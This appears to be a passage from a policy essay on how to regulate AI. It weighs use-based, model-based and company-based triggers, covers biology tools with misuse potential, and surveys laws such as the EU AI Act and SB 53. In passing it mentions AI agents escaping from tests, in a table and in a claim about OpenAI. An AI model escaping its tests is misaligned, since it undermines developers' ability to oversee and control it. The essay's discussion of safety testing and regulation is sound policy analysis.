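Under management-based regulation, companies may produce paperwork instead of safety. BP's official plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live there. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares good regulation of AI to a leash, which allows movement but protects passers-by only while somebody holds it. The EU's Code of Practice is largely management-based, since each company writes its own framework and risk tiers. Its value therefore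 depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough staff to challenge them.

### Specialised biology tools

Specialised AI tools can also be dangerous, so generality is not a reliable sign of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

The figures match the Global Risk Index, produced by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the team found 1,131 tools, identified 367 that might be at the frontier, and chose 57 for detailed assessment. The tools do jobs such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of pathogens. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 received a red rating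 and 15 an amber one. The 23% therefore refers to the 13 red-rated tools out of 57, and the 61.5% to the eight of those 13 that are fully open source.

The team chose the 57 tools to cover a variety of tasks, designs and risky abilities. They are not a random sample even of the 367, so the results do not show that 23% of all AI tools for biology are dangerous. The rating also took availability into account, which makes it less surprising that many red tools are open. The rating was a judgement about potential, and the team still recommended testing the priority tools in greater depth.

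Even so, a few such tools are enough to show that a model can be dangerous without being general. Several of the red tools could help predict mutations that let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Developers do not seem to take more care with the riskier tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the index found no correlation between a tool's dangerous abilities and how easy it is to obtain. Another study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3% of 375 biology tools, or about 11, had any safeguards.

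Rules written for chatbots may miss AI-enabled biological tools. Many of these tools need only modest computing power, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well training compute predicts what they can do. GovAI also says that chatbots may let less skilled people carry out an attack, while some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible.

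Anderljung and colleagues mention a narrow drug-discovery system that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked for them. They still left narrow models out of their proposal, because someone who builds a dangerous one usually intends or foresees the harm, which makes targeted rules and liability easier to apply. That reasoning fits a model built to make viruses more virulent, but it applies less well to tools that scientists build to develop medicines and others then misuse.

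### Breadth as a reason to look

Many general-purpose models pose little risk of catastrophe. A small, outdated language model may write passable emails and summaries but add nothing to what a criminal can already download. The EU in effect accepts this, since it does not require developers to look for dangerous abilities in most general-purpose models.

Supporters of the category can reply that breadth is meant as a reason to assess a model, not as a measure of its danger, because nobody can tell from a broad model's description what it can do. The main hazard of a tool that predicts immune evasion is clear from its description. RAND plans to screen new biology tools partly by having a language model read their technical descriptions, which could work reasonably well. The same method would have been nearly useless for Claude Mythos Preview, because its skill at hacking came from training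 for other things.

This reply justifies requiring a search for dangers in capable general models, but it doesn't justify ignoring narrow tools whose dangers are already clear. Lawmakers could regulate those tools separately, based on what they do. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a suggestion to give only legitimate scientists access to the biological data most open to misuse, and the worry that restricting open data would slow research.

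General-purpose AI can also make a specialised tool more dangerous. Many biology tools are hard for a layperson to operate, but a July 2026 brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that agents built on language models can already choose and run several of them for initial tasks. Zakaria warns that connecting the tools to general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misuse. An assessor who tests the agent and the tool separately may miss this added danger.

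### Who can prevent which harm?

Much of the disagreement comes from generalising from different harms. The tutoring app, hospital note-taker and coding agent have different people well placed to prevent harm, and so do the cases that each side likes to cite:

| Harm | Who is best placed to prevent it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats private data from its training | The model's developer | Only the developer controls the data and the training |
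| A criminal sends phishing emails | Email services | They can check the link |
| A bank unfairly refuses a loan | The bank, with information from the developer | The bank knows the applicants and makes the decision |
| An agent escapes from a test | The developer | There are no customers yet |
| Someone orders DNA for a dangerous virus | The company that makes the DNA | It sees the order |

Defences outside the model also need upkeep, as the last row shows. Zakaria describes how Microsoft researchers used AI to design protein-coding sequences that kept a harmful structure but got past DNA companies' screening tools. The finding led to better screening, but if a criminal had found the weakness first, the companies might have learned of it too late.

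### Can testers find the danger in the model alone?

Tests of a model can find some dangerous abilities, such as Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. But the testers gave that model a network to attack, so they were testing more than the model. The biology trials with novices likewise measured what a person and a model could do together.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing a model for misuse will always show that misuse is possible. They would instead use tests as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They also want outsiders to run the tests, because a developer that discovers a hacking ability it cannot remove will have to admit to releasing a dangerous product. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar problem with laws that apply only once a model has shown a dangerous ability, because a developer has fewer duties under such laws if it does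 less to look for those abilities.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is some evidence against this fear, since the company looked for the ability, announced it and restricted access. But one company's choice is a weak basis for a law, and OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its agents were escaping. A legal duty to test models before anyone knows what they can do would remove the incentive not to look.

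### What the rules cost small companies

Gebru and colleagues fear that rules on use would push the developer's work onto customers with less money and less access. A simple comparison shows when this matters. Suppose testing a model once costs its developer U, and n companies build on it. Each spends d if it has to test everything itself, or c if it can rely on the developer's results. Testing the model first is cheaper overall if

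U < n × (d − c)

If U were $5 million, d $50,000 and c $10,000 (all invented figures), the developer's test would save money overall once more than 125 companies used the model. For a model with thousands of customers, the saving would be large. But c never falls to zero, because a developer's tests cannot show whether a note-taker suits a particular hospital.

Rules on use can also reach many companies. HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs or to services such as banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill might have covered even advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

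Their example is a small business, but they say the bill exempted users that count as small businesses under federal rules. The example is more convincing for a medium-sized company. They also fear that the paperwork would lead senior managers to take over decisions about AI, when new technologies usually spread best if staff throughout a company can experiment. Neither they nor Gebru and colleagues estimate the costs.

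CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that rules covering only the models most expensive to train avoid burdening small developers. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this approach depended on better models needing ever more computing power. As small developers build more capable models with less computing power, lawmakers will increasingly have to choose between sparing those developers and covering every dangerous model.

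### How existing laws combine the three

No major law relies on one answer throughout. Separating the trigger from the duties makes the mixture easier to see:

| Law | Trigger | What the duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Use | The system in that use |
| EU AI Act, top tier | The model's ability, usually presumed from compute | The model; under the Code, also the company's security and management |
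| California, SB 53 | The model's compute, and the developer's revenue for heavier duties | The developer's handling of catastrophic risk, including internal use |
| US medical device law | Declared medical purpose | The finished device |

California's law resembles a compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider, in which a model brings a company under the law but the duties extend to the company's conduct. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, three American states had passed laws requiring safety frameworks for frontier AI by mid-2026. ARI also reports that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. This regulates individual models, but without published rules that developers could plan around.

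As more governments legislate, their definitions may diverge. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal centre develop and update a common definition based on dangerous abilities. A company-based approach would avoid part of that problem. In July 2026 Lawfare reported that the US executive branch was considering such an approach, modelled on finance, in which a self-regulatory organisation's rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise the organisation, and members could appeal to that agency and then to the federal courts. Critics expect such a body to either be captured by the industry or stifle it, and the proposals so far include little detail on how its governance would prevent either outcome.
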